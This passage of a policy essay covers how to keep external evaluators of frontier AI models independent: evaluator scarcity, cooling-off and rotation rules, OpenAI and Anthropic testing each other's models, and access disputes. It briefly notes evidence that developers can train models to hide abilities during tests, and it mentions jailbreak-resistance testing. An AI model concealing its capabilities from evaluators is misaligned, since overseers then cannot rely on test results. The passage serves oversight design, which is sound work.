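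The threat of losing official status is also less believable when there are few evaluators. Gujarat's regulator could probably replace a dishonest auditor fairly easily, but if only three organizations can evaluate AI agents inside a laboratory, a fund that expels one loses a third of its capacity. The Frontier Model Forum also thinks that few organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Its members would benefit if compulsory audits started slowly, but METR's small staff suggests that the shortage is real.

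Random assignment is also less useful when few evaluators are available. Suppose a clearinghouse has accredited five organizations, but two have financial ties to Laboratory A, one lacks the necessary security and one is already busy. Only one organization can then be chosen, and Laboratory A can predict which. The fund could use more of the available evaluators by assigning individuals from different organizations to a joint team, so that one person's conflict doesn't exclude a whole organization.

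AI companies can also influence what the evaluator measures. Thurnherr and colleagues point to evidence that developers can train models to hide particular abilities during tests. An evaluator who can examine the training process is more likely to notice this than one who can only send the model questions, but that access requires the company's cooperation or a legal right to the records.

### Auditors who take a job with the client

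A central fund would stop companies from rewarding evaluators with another contract, but companies could still offer individual evaluators jobs. In accounting, such hiring is restricted by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor had also earned millions from it in consulting fees. The act bars an accounting firm from auditing a public company if one of the company's top executives or financial officers worked on the company's audit for that firm in the previous year.

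The rule restricts the accounting firm rather than the person who changed jobs. This makes sense because former colleagues may trust the new finance chief too much, and the finance chief knows how they work. A large company can usually find another accounting firm for a year.

The same rule could do harm in AI. If a METR evaluator joined Anthropic to write its risk reports, METR would have to stop assessing Anthropic for a year. Anthropic could therefore silence its best-informed critic by hiring one of the critic's staff, whether or not it meant to. A better rule would restrict the individual. Evaluators could agree not to take a job at a company for a year after assessing it, and the fund could pay them enough to make that acceptable.

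American auditing standards require auditors to tell their firm about job talks with a client, and require the firm to take them off that client's audit. By that standard, METR should have removed the evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic instead of only disclosing the talks.

Rotation is meant to keep evaluators from gradually becoming loyal to a company. Koivula and Tlaie would require assessors who work with a single company to move on after a set period. *Outsider Oversight*, a 2022 survey of audit systems in other fields, found that only a minority required rotation. Rotating whole organizations would waste what they had learned about a laboratory's systems and expose each laboratory's secrets to more outsiders. Rotating individuals within a team would preserve more of the knowledge. The EU's AI Office plans to discuss embedded evaluators at a workshop in January 2027, and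 the European Commission's *Call for participants* lists cooling-off periods and the rotation of individuals among the possible safeguards.

### Laboratories that test each other's models

If there are too few independent experts, a company could ask its competitors to evaluate its models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with their in-house safety tests, and they published their results that August. Each relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

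Each company found both strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 model behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were good at following the proper order of instructions, but did less well than OpenAI's reasoning models on some tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

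The results are hard to compare because each company used its own tests. Engineers usually develop such tests while working on their own models, and may have fixed many of the faults the tests reveal. A rival's model has not been run on these tests before, so a poor result could reflect a real weakness or just an unfamiliar test.

Staff at a rival company know how frontier models go wrong and have no loyalty to the company whose model they are testing, but they gain if that model looks unsafe. They may also withhold criticism if they expect the other company to test their own model next. Suppose publishing a damaging finding would bring a company $2 million in new business, but a hostile report in return would cost it $5 million. If the company puts the chance of retaliation at 20 percent, the expected cost is $1 million and it gains by publishing. At 80 percent, the expected cost is $4 million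 and it does better to keep quiet. Rivals may therefore be harsh if they test each other's models only once and lenient if they do so regularly.

Each company in such an exchange chooses its partner, pays its own staff and can withdraw access. A few weeks before the results appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude models, accusing OpenAI of breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing, but OpenAI had no independent right to that access. Laboratories are also least likely to show their training methods to rivals, so exchanges suit released models much better than the internal systems that embedded evaluators examine.

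A fund or government institute could keep most of the rivals' expertise by using their tests but leaving the judgment to a neutral evaluator. Laboratory B would supply its tests and explain how to run them, and the evaluator would run them on both A's model and B's. B would be much like a medical panel member who has a conflict of interest and may join the discussion but not vote. The evaluator would still need to check whether B had chosen tests that its own model was bound to pass.

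### Secrecy and control over access

Even if a clearinghouse chose the evaluator and a fund paid for the evaluation, the company could still provide an old model, allow only three days for testing and withhold internal records. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. They add that the EU's code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

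The Frontier Model Forum describes developers engaging assessors at the "times and depths" most likely to produce useful results. Developers know when a model is ready for a meaningful test, but choosing the timing also lets them delay a test until a release is too close to stop. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites calls for a legal "safe harbour" for researchers who examine models without an invitation, because they may lose their access or face legal threats.

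Companies have a serious argument for keeping some control, since an evaluator could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that outsiders work on the company's own servers, so they can test the model without taking it away. Koivula and Tlaie suggest secure test environments and encrypted analysis. These methods protect the model better than they protect ideas, because an evaluator who has read about a new training method will still know it after moving to a competitor's laboratory. Cooling-off periods between competing laboratories would help but would make the shortage of evaluators worse.

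Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes over access to an arbitrator whose decisions bind both sides. The arbitrator would have to act quickly, since a ruling after the model's release would come too late to affect it. A law could require a company that refused access to delay the release until the arbitrator decided. A company with a good reason for secrecy would then want a quick ruling as much as the evaluator did.
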